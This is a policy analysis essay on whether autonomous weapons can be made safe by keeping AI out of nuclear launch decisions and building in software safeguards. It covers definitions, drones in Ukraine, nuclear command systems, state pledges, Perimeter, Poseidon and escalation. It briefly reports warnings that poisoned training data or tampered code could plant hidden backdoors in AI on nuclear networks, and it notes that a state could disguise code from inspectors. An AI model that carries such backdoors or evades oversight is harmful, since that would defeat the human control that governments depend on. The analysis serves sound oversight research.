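# Can autonomous weapons be made safe by denying them nuclear access and programming in safeguards?

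## The proposal, its premises and its terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The idea predates the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably fits this description, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). More recently, small onboard computers have become able to recognize a truck, a fuel tank or a person in a camera image, which makes autonomy possible in cheap, ordinary weapons.

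Armies want such weapons largely because a drone that finds its own target doesn't need a radio link to a pilot. Most military drones depend on a continuous link, and they crash or drift off course when an enemy jams it. A drone that finds its own target also needs no pilot. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, count three to six people for one small piloted drone to hit one target, in *Defining Autonomy* (2026). In Ukraine, pilots have become prime targets, as Kramer reported for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (August 2026).

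Governments have debated limits on autonomous weapons since 2013, when the subject was taken up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A decade later, the United Nations called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. No such treaty existed by mid-2026. Just Security argues that this is partly because states disagree about what the terms mean.

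A common proposal would let armies use autonomous weapons if the weapons have no access to nuclear weapons and their software limits what they may attack. The usual objection is that programmed limits fail in combat, when there is little time, information is bad and the enemy is trying to cause mistakes.

### What counts as autonomous

Much of the debate uses definitions from the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which President Trump ordered the department to revise in June 2026. In the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself after activation. Some autonomous weapons are also operator-supervised, meaning an operator can step in and end an engagement "before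 unacceptable levels of damage occur". These definitions depend on the term selection, which means picking out an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack.

When a crew fires a homing missile at a ship, the missile switches on its seeker near the end of its flight and steers itself into the hull. It is semi-autonomous because a person chose the ship. The definition does not require the missile to be able to tell that ship from another. The department counts "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is within the seeker's view when the seeker comes on. If a ferry strays into view, the missile may hit the ferry instead, but it still counts as semi-autonomous.

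A warship's close-in defence gun is a different case. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, its radar picks up an incoming missile, a computer checks the missile's speed and course against set criteria, and the gun fires. The gun is autonomous because nobody selects the missile, which a sailor would have only seconds to do. It is also operator-supervised because a crew member can shut it off, although a person with only seconds to act may not be able to supervise it much.

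Harpy is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it detects a certain type of target, in this case a transmitting radar, and then dives on it. The operator chooses the area and the type of target but not the particular radar. Under the directive, choosing a type does not count as selecting a target. A "specific target group" must be discrete, such as one particular formation of tanks, and cannot be a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. A munition like this is therefore autonomous, and if it flies without a data link, nobody supervises it.

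A second set of terms classifies weapons in roughly the same way, by the human's role. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each engagement. With a human *on the loop*, a person can stop an engagement but need not approve it. With the human *out of the loop*, a person can do neither once the weapon is active. Just Security matches "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with the operator-supervised one, though the match is only approximate. For instance, a person approves the homing missile's attack on one ship before launch, but it may be impossible to recall the missile afterward.

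The boundary between the categories becomes unclear in use. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers those tanks, or whether the commander who approved it is responsible for what the drones hit.

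A drone's category depends on policy as well as engineering. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided, and the company has marketed them with an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call on whether to strike. A change in the rules for its use could therefore move the same drone from one category to the other, with no new hardware. Bondar and Mande would also extend the definition to the command software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones, because they expect that software to select targets without a human soon.

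### What is in use in 2026

CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, where software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is routine. Most of this software handles only terminal guidance, keeping the drone locked on to a target that a pilot has picked during the last stretch of the flight. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that appeared in February 2025, reportedly finds and selects targets by itself. Even so, Bondar and Mande judged in mid-2026 that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and works out how to strike it, though they thought the V2U came closest. Later in the same paper they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier judgement unless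 the two phrases refer to different levels of autonomy. The directive's definition is certainly less demanding than end-to-end autonomy, since it requires only that a weapon select and engage targets.

Newer evidence has weakened the CSIS judgement. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer reported that its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station and left the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, to the software. It hit a wall on the way in and exploded. Most of the evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas on the drones and said that the unencrypted code showed which objects the software had learned to attack. Nvidia confirmed that wreckage of two such drones contained one of its minicomputers, which fits the account but does not show what selected the target. It is also arguable whether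 the drone counts as an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the gas station. According to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets with no operator, using circuit boards that cost about $100. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, described drones that strike wherever they happen to be once defenders have knocked them off target, as reported by Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*. Weapons that meet the directive's definition are very probably in combat already, whether or not they meet the stricter CSIS test.

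### The argument in five premises

Laid out as an argument, the proposal runs like this:

1. States can keep autonomous systems from deciding on or carrying out the use of nuclear weapons. This rule is the *nuclear exclusion*.
2. Without nuclear access, the worst effects of autonomous weapons fall short of catastrophe.
3. *Programmed safeguards*, meaning limits in a weapon's software or hardware that block, stop or narrow its use of force, can express the limits that matter and keep errors tolerably rare.
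4. Safeguards and human supervision keep working in combat.
5. States at war keep both the exclusion and the safeguards in place.

Therefore, states can field weapons restricted in this way safely.

The proposal is appealing because some nuclear states have already pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and the directive already calls for designers to limit where and for how long a weapon can operate. The proposal would also permit the ship's gun, which few people want to ban and which could hardly work if a sailor had to approve every shot.

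The nuclear exclusion limits what a machine may launch, but not what an ordinary autonomous weapon may hit, or how a nuclear-armed government reacts when that weapon hits something the government cares about. A state could honour the exclusion fully and still find that a conventional drone had started the crisis, so the second premise has to be defended separately.

A safeguard might be a boundary on the map, a time limit, a list of permitted target types or a switch that returns control to an operator. The third premise holds only if someone can write the limit in a form that a machine can apply and the remaining errors are tolerably rare. Writing the limit is simple for "stay inside this box" and much harder for "do not attack a soldier who is trying to surrender". On errors, the Department of Defense's directive aims to reduce *unintended engagements*, attacks on people or objects that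 commanders or operators did not mean to attack, to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide what is acceptable, and the answer depends on the number of attacks. An error rate of one in a thousand means one mistake in a campaign of 1,000 attacks, but a hundred mistakes a month in a war with 100,000 autonomous attacks a month. CSIS reports that Ukraine already uses hundreds of thousands of drones of all kinds every month.

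The premises about combat and about wartime policy can fail separately. An enemy may jam or fool the sensors a safeguard relies on, so that it fails even though everyone on the weapon's own side wants it to work. Or a government that is losing may order its engineers to remove a safeguard that works as designed. Better testing helps with the first problem but not the second.

### Three standards of "safe"

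People who argue about this proposal often mean different things by its last word.

On the most permissive standard, a weapon is safe if it causes *no catastrophe*, meaning no nuclear war and no killing on a comparable scale, by any route. This standard allows many smaller errors. The case that a weapon would meet it depends on the nuclear exclusion, on the claim that non-nuclear effects stay bounded, and on states keeping to the exclusion in wartime.

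A weapon can instead be safe in the sense of *no worse than human soldiers* doing the same job. This standard concerns average performance, and whether a weapon meets it depends on what it is compared with. A self-targeting drone may seem safe compared with an artillery shell, which hits whatever is where it lands, but unsafe compared with a drone that has an attentive pilot and a working camera. Under this standard, the proposal depends mainly on its premises about safeguards, because the machine has to match human error rates in real fighting as well as on a test range.

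The strictest reading of "safe" for most purposes is *lawful in each attack*. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to hold back when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. These duties apply to each attack separately, so a good record does not excuse a later strike that breaches them. But a commander who took proper care and made an honest mistake has not necessarily broken the law.

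The argument can succeed on one of these standards and fail on another. Suppose a sentry weapon attacks armed people inside a marked zone and misidentifies civilians half as often as tired conscripts do. It is more accurate than the soldiers and poses no risk of catastrophe. But if it cannot recognise a surrender, it will sometimes attack people whom the law protects, and its lower error rate does not make those attacks lawful.

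An attack could also lead to nuclear war even if every engagement in it is lawful. Enemy military radars are normally lawful targets, and a swarm might destroy twenty of them without harming a civilian. But if some of those radars also warn the enemy's leaders of nuclear attack, the leaders may mistake the raid for the start of a nuclear strike.

Averages are a poor guide to that kind of risk. Suppose each autonomous attack has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. If the attacks are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a catastrophe is (1 − 0.000001)^*n*. After a million attacks, that chance is about 37 percent, so a catastrophe is more likely than not, even though the weapon's ordinary error rate might look excellent throughout. The one-in-a-million figure is invented. Human crews can also start wars by accident, so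 the relevant risk is the amount autonomy adds, and counting mistaken strikes would not reveal it.

The assessment of the Zaporizhzhia strike depends on the standard applied. Three deaths are not a catastrophe in the sense used here. A single crash into a wall is little evidence of whether a pilot would have done better. The legal problem began with the choice of targets, before the software was involved. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks. Software that kept strictly to its list of permitted targets would have made such an attack more accurate, but not more lawful.

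### The main camps

Rights groups and the International Red Cross oppose AI weapons without a human in the loop because, in their view, such weapons leave machines to interpret the law of war. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) treats military AI as inevitable and favors governing it over banning it, through human control, design constraints and oversight across a system's life. US policy is broadly similar. When the Pentagon reissued its directive, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Some experts go further and argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a munition that can observe its target before striking is safer than one that cannot.

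A last group worries mainly about falling behind. Bondar and Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every engagement. The Pentagon is moving in their direction. In a memo of 30 November 2026, it set 1 October 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. This group can accept every safeguard on the list in peacetime. But if it is right about how strong competitive pressure will be, there is also reason to doubt that states at war will keep safeguards that slow them down.

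## Keeping machines out of nuclear launch decisions

A drone that hunts tanks has no nuclear warhead, no launch codes and no link to the people who hold them, so keeping it away from nuclear weapons takes little effort. The nuclear exclusion is harder to apply to the nuclear arsenal, which has run on computers for decades. Those computers are part of *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use. Chris McGuire, a former US official who pushed for the American pledge of human control, complained in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people misstate the idea as "no AI in NC3", which he called "profoundly wrong". In his view, the president must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI has to be used throughout the rest of the system.

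### Five kinds of access

Whether the first premise holds depends on what counts as nuclear access. A machine could do at least five different jobs in a nuclear force.

A machine could *decide whether to use* nuclear weapons. To prevent this, a state must ensure that no computer can trigger a launch, even under conditions that people set in advance, and that a political leader gives the order each time. This is the easiest rule to accept. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, finds no serious proposal to hand the decision to a computer. Leaders also have a selfish reason to refuse, since a machine that could start a nuclear war would take that power from them.

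A machine could also *execute the order*, which involves checking that it is genuine, passing it on, unlocking the weapons and launching them. According to the same article, people pass the order down a chain of command in every known arrangement, and no leader has a button that ignites rocket engines. Excluding machines here means keeping people at the steps where somebody must act, rather than replacing them with a data link. This makes the process slower, and a state that plans to launch before enemy warheads land may have only minutes to complete it.

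The third job is *informing the decision*, through early warning of an attack and software that suggests responses. Machines can hardly be excluded completely from this job, because satellites and radars produce far more data than people could turn into missile tracks by hand. A workable rule would have to cover what people can see and do. It might require analysts to have the unprocessed data, a second source of data that doesn't share the first one's faults, and the authority to reject a warning.

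*Steering a nuclear delivery vehicle* is a fourth. Every ballistic missile already guides itself to coordinates that people chose before launch, and nobody proposes to ban that. A sensible rule would forbid the vehicle from choosing its own target or time of attack. A stricter rule would require that people be able to stop the weapon until it explodes, which would exclude every ballistic missile in service because no crew can recall one. The first rule may become harder to maintain. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, described to ChinaTalk a future in which a president approves one broad attack option and autonomous systems already in the region carry it out, with no separate approval for each strike. He added that no US nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now.

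Finally, a state could *host AI software on NC3 networks* for work unrelated to launching, such as predicting when a part will fail. Some of this is harmless, such as the sentence completion in word processors that staff probably already use to write reports about missiles. But shared networks give attackers a way in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns of poisoned training data and tampered code that could plant hidden backdoors, distort warning data or leak secrets. To keep AI off these networks, a government would need an inventory of every program and connection. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary military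 networks feed into them.

The common proposal would exclude AI from deciding and executing, and probably from the part of steering that involves choosing a target. It does not cover informing and hosting, where most of the AI is going. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, surveyed official documents and trade reports and found signs of AI in the maintenance, testing and stockpile management of US nuclear forces, and in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms.

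### Locks, crews and codes

Existing barriers to unauthorized launch date from long before modern AI, and their designers had thieves, rogue officers and accidents in mind. For an American land-based missile, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The president talks to advisers over a secure line, picks an attack option and proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. Nobody else has to agree.
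2. A military command centre sends the launch crews a short encrypted message with the war plan, the launch time, an authentication code and an unlock code.
3. In an underground launch centre, two officers open a safe and compare the authentication code with sealed codes stored inside.
4. If the codes match, the officers enter the unlock code and turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.
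5. A crew in a second launch centre normally has to do the same before any missile leaves its silo.

Steps 3 to 5 apply the two-person rule, under which nobody handles or launches a nuclear weapon alone. Many bombs also carry a coded lock, or *permissive action link*, which keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Modern versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. Practice varies between countries, and British submarine crews can reportedly launch their missiles without a code from shore.

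These barriers work well against a machine that has no authority. A program that sends a launch order without the right codes will fail at step 3, and a drone that picked up a locked bomb couldn't arm it. The barriers also give several people a chance to notice that something is wrong.

These safeguards don't prevent a launch based on bad information. If a president orders a launch because of a false alarm, the order passes every check, since authentication confirms only who sent it. The two-person rule doesn't help because it applies only below the president. The locks also can't prevent a government from automating its own launch procedure. They open for the correct code whether an officer or a computer enters it, so the human steps last only as long as the government wants to keep them.

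### What states have promised

The five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes, along with India and Pakistan, have made statements in favour of human control over nuclear weapons. Except for part of the Congress entry, the wording in the table comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026. The fact sheet lists no statement by Israel or North Korea.

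| Statement | Key wording | Jobs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Deciding, executing, and informing where "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Deciding |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Deciding (assumed), executing, and part of hosting |
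| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Deciding, executing, informing |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | human judgment has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Deciding; the rest is unclear |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear, as it doesn't single out nuclear weapons |
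| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Deciding |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Deciding |

The three-power text of 2022 has the widest scope, because "informing" also covers the work of analysts who judge a warning. But it is vague about which actions are critical, and Shanahan notes that it never mentions AI. Pakistan has accepted similar language by endorsing the *Blueprint for Action*, which came out of a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI.

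The Biden–Xi statement is much narrower. Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden administration, "wouldn't call it an agreement", though he counted it as a win to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting. Saalman observes that a year later China's white paper returned to older wording about "relevant" weapon systems. That wording presumably covers nuclear weapons, but China's commitment was clearer in 2024.

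Section 1638 is mostly about execution, but it also lists the validation of messages from command authorities among the things that AI should not compromise. This makes it the only text in the table that touches on software inside the networks. It is a statement of policy and sets no penalty.

A small change in the American wording may matter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The May 2026 report still promises a human in the loop for informing and executing those decisions, but it omits "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation, and the drafters may simply have wanted a shorter one. Read literally, though, the new sentence no longer requires a person at every critical step, and a single person somewhere in the warning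 chain would satisfy it.

Russia's statement sounds broad but doesn't tie the "decisive role" to any particular step. Russia has also opposed using terms like "meaningful human control" in international agreements. It correctly argues that international law doesn't define them, though this objection also suits a state that wants few constraints.

None of the eight texts explains what human control requires in practice. The closest is the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop, which concerns operators who select and authorize targets. That definition works for a missile battery but doesn't settle whether an analyst who reads an AI summary of radar data is in the loop. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states may even disagree on whether human control means a human in the loop or on the loop.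 An operational definition would specify the steps, the number of people at each, and the information and time they must have. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute where Su and Wan work, had already urged states to decide how much human control is required and to draw red lines.

An essay in War on the Rocks proposes adding a numerical ceiling on the acceptable probability of an accidental launch. The ceiling is attractive because it would cover both human and machine errors, but nobody could check compliance from the historical record. Zero accidental nuclear launches in 80 years is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with any constant risk up to about 3.7 percent a year, since (1 − 0.037)^80 is roughly 0.05. A regulator would have to estimate the risk from component failure rates and near misses, and the estimate would be least reliable for new software.

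Some governments dislike the whole approach. An early draft of a 2023 US-led declaration on military AI included a sentence on human control of nuclear use, but the US removed it when it sought wider support. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons had worried that promising human control might make it seem legitimate for humans to use nuclear weapons.

### Did the American ban of 2024 survive?

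The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) was firmer than a declaration. For a time, it prohibited agencies from using AI to remove people from any step critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Breaking Defense (2024) described this as one of the few blanket bans in a document that mostly allowed AI if agencies followed a checklist. But the ban covered only uses of AI "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human, so an agency that automated one task after another for speed might not have broken it, even if the human was left with nothing to judge.

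The ban has very probably lapsed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum doesn't name the 2024 framework, but it is hard to read "associated guidance" as excluding it. The framework's opening describes it as fulfilling a requirement of Biden's memorandum, and the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* called it a subsidiary document at the time. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a US privacy group, notes that the new memorandum doesn't replace the framework with anything comparable.

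NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex within 90 days, by early September, and that annex could contain a nuclear rule. Section 1638 also supports the policy, and a presidential memorandum can't repeal it. The administration had repeated the human-in-the-loop pledge to the NPT conference only a month before the memorandum. The US therefore still states the policy, but it no longer has the one public document that made it a prohibition on agencies.

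### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system called Oko signalled that the US had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported it as a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

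Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would only invite retaliation. He knew the system was new and didn't trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although they could not have seen missiles that early in flight. He admitted that he had been far from certain.

The story doesn't prove that one man prevented a nuclear war, though it is often told that way. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and Soviet commanders could have checked radar for confirmation before acting. Still, relations were terrible that month, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and a confirmed warning would have left the leadership a few minutes to decide.

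Petrov's role matters for the nuclear exclusion because he informed launch decisions rather than making them. If the Soviet Union had replaced him with software that passed every alert upward as confirmed, a human leader would still have made the decision, and the arrangement would have satisfied the Biden–Xi statement and India's pledge. It would arguably have breached the 2022 three-power text, because judging a warning is critical to informing a decision.

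### Would AI have done better?

Supporters of AI in early warning can point to the same incident, since better software might have recognized the reflections and not raised the alarm. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes a program that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of past launches, or detect a failing sensor by its odd readings. Sensor faults have caused several nuclear false alarms, so this last use might be the most valuable. A system that misses fewer real attacks would also help, because a government that trusts its warning has less reason to fire early out of fear. Faster analysis could also give a president a few more minutes to think.

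A rough calculation shows how much this could achieve. Let *p* be the chance of a real attack on a given day, *h* the chance that the system detects one, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The probability that an alarm is real is then

*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose that *p* is one in a million, *h* is 99 percent and *f* is one in 10,000, or about one false alarm every 27 years. Only about 1 percent of alarms would be real. If AI cuts false alarms tenfold, the figure rises to about 9 percent. That is a large gain, mostly because nine out of ten false alarms never happen, but the right response to an alarm is still to doubt it. In a severe crisis, *p* might be one in a thousand, and an alarm would be 91 percent likely to be real with the old system and 99 percent with the new. These numbers are invented, but they show that how likely an alarm is to be real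 depends heavily on *p*. Estimating *p* takes a judgement about politics and the enemy's intentions, which no missile sensor can supply. Petrov's first reason for doubt was a judgement of this kind.

A better system could also make officers less likely to question an alarm, because they may never have seen a false one. There is also little data to train such a system on, since nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack and there have been few nuclear crises.

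*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* takes the objection furthest, describing a hypothetical system that automates every step from collecting satellite and radar data to giving a national leader a confident recommendation. The leader would still make the decision, but this human control would be nominal because the leader would know only what the system had provided and have no independent way to judge it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, would make the problem worse.

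The article's historical example is less convincing. In November 1979 a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack ended up in a live US warning computer. The article argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have taken the attack for real, because a realistic tape contains everything a real attack would. That is true if the software gets its data from the contaminated computer. American officers resolved the alarm within minutes by checking with the radar and satellite stations directly, and software with its own connections to those stations could have done the same. The case is better evidence for keeping separate sources of information than for keeping AI out, since officers who saw only a processed summary would have had nothing to check it against.

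### Perimeter

Soviet engineers built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, in case an American strike killed the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. It entered service in 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty.

According to former Soviet officers and designers, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, shaking and radiation, and check whether its links to the general staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a protected bunker. They could fire rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on whether the system also has a mode that needs no officers.

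The version of Perimeter with officers arguably respects the exclusion, because people activate it and carry out the launch. But the machine determines when the power to launch moves from the national leadership to a handful of officers who may know only what it shows them. The command rockets then automate part of the execution. A version without officers would break every pledge in the table that covers the launch decision, unless switching the system on counts as the human decision.

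There is a serious argument that Perimeter made the world safer. A leader who is sure of retaliation can wait out a doubtful warning, whereas one who fears losing everything in the first strike must launch at once or risk never launching. A partly automated retaliation system could therefore reduce the pressure that made Petrov's alarm dangerous. But a real but limited nuclear explosion, combined with a communications failure, could register in the system as the destruction of the government. The argument also depends on the officers having a real say in whether to launch.

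Su and colleagues report that Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the forces had not fully studied even the AI they were introducing for routine tasks. His judgement is about the current technology, so Russia's position could change as the technology does.

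### Poseidon

President Putin presented Poseidon in 2018 as an uncrewed underwater vehicle, in effect a giant torpedo, powered by a nuclear reactor and armed with a nuclear warhead. After a submarine carries it to sea, it could cross an ocean to attack a port or coastal city. In October 2025, Putin announced a test in which it ran on its reactor.

The difficulty with Poseidon is steering it. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a vehicle at depth would be out of normal contact. An intercontinental missile can't be called back either, but it arrives in about half an hour. A torpedo that covers 8,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour must navigate, and perhaps avoid defenders, by itself for more than three days, and the war could end in that time. Russia may have a way to stop the weapon, or may plan to use it only when there would be no reason to call it back, but it hasn't explained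 which.

If a person picks the target city before launch, Poseidon isn't an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because it doesn't select its target. It would also comply with a promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire told ChinaTalk that he would be comfortable with a further clear ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems, since they might add little to existing missiles and the value of a clear ban could outweigh that small benefit. To cover Poseidon, such a ban would have to restrict how long a nuclear weapon may travel out of contact, as well as who chooses the target. In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to prohibit spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system, but it would not have bound Russia.

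A ban would be easiest to apply to vehicles built only for nuclear use, and harder to apply to drones that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Saalman points out that the US requires "human control" in nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force, and it is unclear which standard should govern the design of an aircraft built for both roles.

### What rivals could verify

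Satellites can photograph silos, submarines and missile tests, which is why past treaties limited them. A rival could check a ban on Poseidon reasonably well by looking for its carrier submarines, bases and tests. Inspectors could also visit a launch centre and confirm that it has two seats and two key switches.

Inspectors could not confirm that the keys are still needed for a launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that nobody can tell what a computer does without seeing the code that runs on it, and that a determined state could disguise the code's purpose or change it after the inspectors left. No government would show a rival its warning software anyway, because the same access would reveal how to deceive it. The article concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command are fundamentally unverifiable, which seems right for software that informs decisions.

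Weaker measures remain possible. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wants nuclear states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, accept independent audits and discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A state could lie in its reports, but it would have to decide which uses of AI it considers acceptable, and rivals could ask questions. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, writes that the nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on putting the principle into practice. The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026.

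How much the lack of verification matters depends on the machine's job. A government wants to control its own nuclear weapons, so it has reason to keep machines out of the launch decision even if its rivals cheat. In early warning, however, a rival's faster system creates pressure to speed up one's own. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but thought that its spread into neighbouring systems was "all but certain". A year later Kimball described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command and control itself. Outsiders can't easily tell which description is closer to the truth. The three governments can't easily tell about one another either, so a state may wrongly believe that its rival has automated retaliation and plan accordingly.

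## How weapons without nuclear access could still cause catastrophe

The proposal's second premise is that autonomous weapons without nuclear access cannot cause a catastrophe. That is false if such weapons could provoke a leader into starting a nuclear war, or if large numbers of them could kill on a vast scale with ordinary explosives.

Whether weapons without nuclear access could cause a catastrophe depends partly on how the word is defined. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad in some other way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term for harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population. A nuclear war between great powers could meet either definition, but a drone attack that killed 50,000 people would meet neither, even though it would be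 among the worst massacres of the century. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that every step from a first failure to a global disaster needs its own evidence, because support for one step doesn't carry over to the rest.

### Attacks on entangled forces

Nuclear and conventional forces often share bases, sensors, networks or vehicles, an overlap specialists call *entanglement*. The satellites that warn the US of a nuclear attack also help it shoot down conventional missiles. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Acton (2018) argued in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that this sharing could lead to *inadvertent escalation*, in which one side makes a conflict more severe without expecting to.

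Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, describe several ways it could happen. One of them runs like this:

1. In a conventional war, Russia uses its early-warning radars to track American satellites, which could help it shoot them down.
2. The US attacks the radars to protect its satellites.
3. Russian leaders lose part of their ability to see a nuclear strike coming, and can't tell whether that was the purpose of the attack.
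4. They disperse mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or issue nuclear threats.
5. American leaders take these steps as preparations for a Russian first strike and respond in kind.

China might also attack US warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get through regional defences, and Washington might believe that a nuclear attack was next. Even if it didn't, it might worry about losing the sensors it would need to destroy Chinese nuclear missiles later in the war, and feel that it had to attack the missiles at once. Acton later clarified that such an attack on Chinese or Russian missiles would almost certainly fail, though political leaders may not fully understand this.

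None of this requires autonomy, since a cruise missile can destroy a radar, but autonomy matters more for mobile targets. Acton and his co-authors worry that the US might attack nuclear-armed Chinese missiles after mistaking them for similar conventional ones. Neither a drone's camera nor a pilot can see which warhead a DF-26 carries. Commanders who know which brigade is in the area might call off a pilot's attack, but a drone searching without a data link wouldn't receive that order.

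The problem has probably grown. Acton (2019) pointed out in *For Better or for Worse* that the US had cut the number of backup systems in its nuclear command network to save money after the Cold War, so each loss does more damage. Kimball (2026) warned in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems further.

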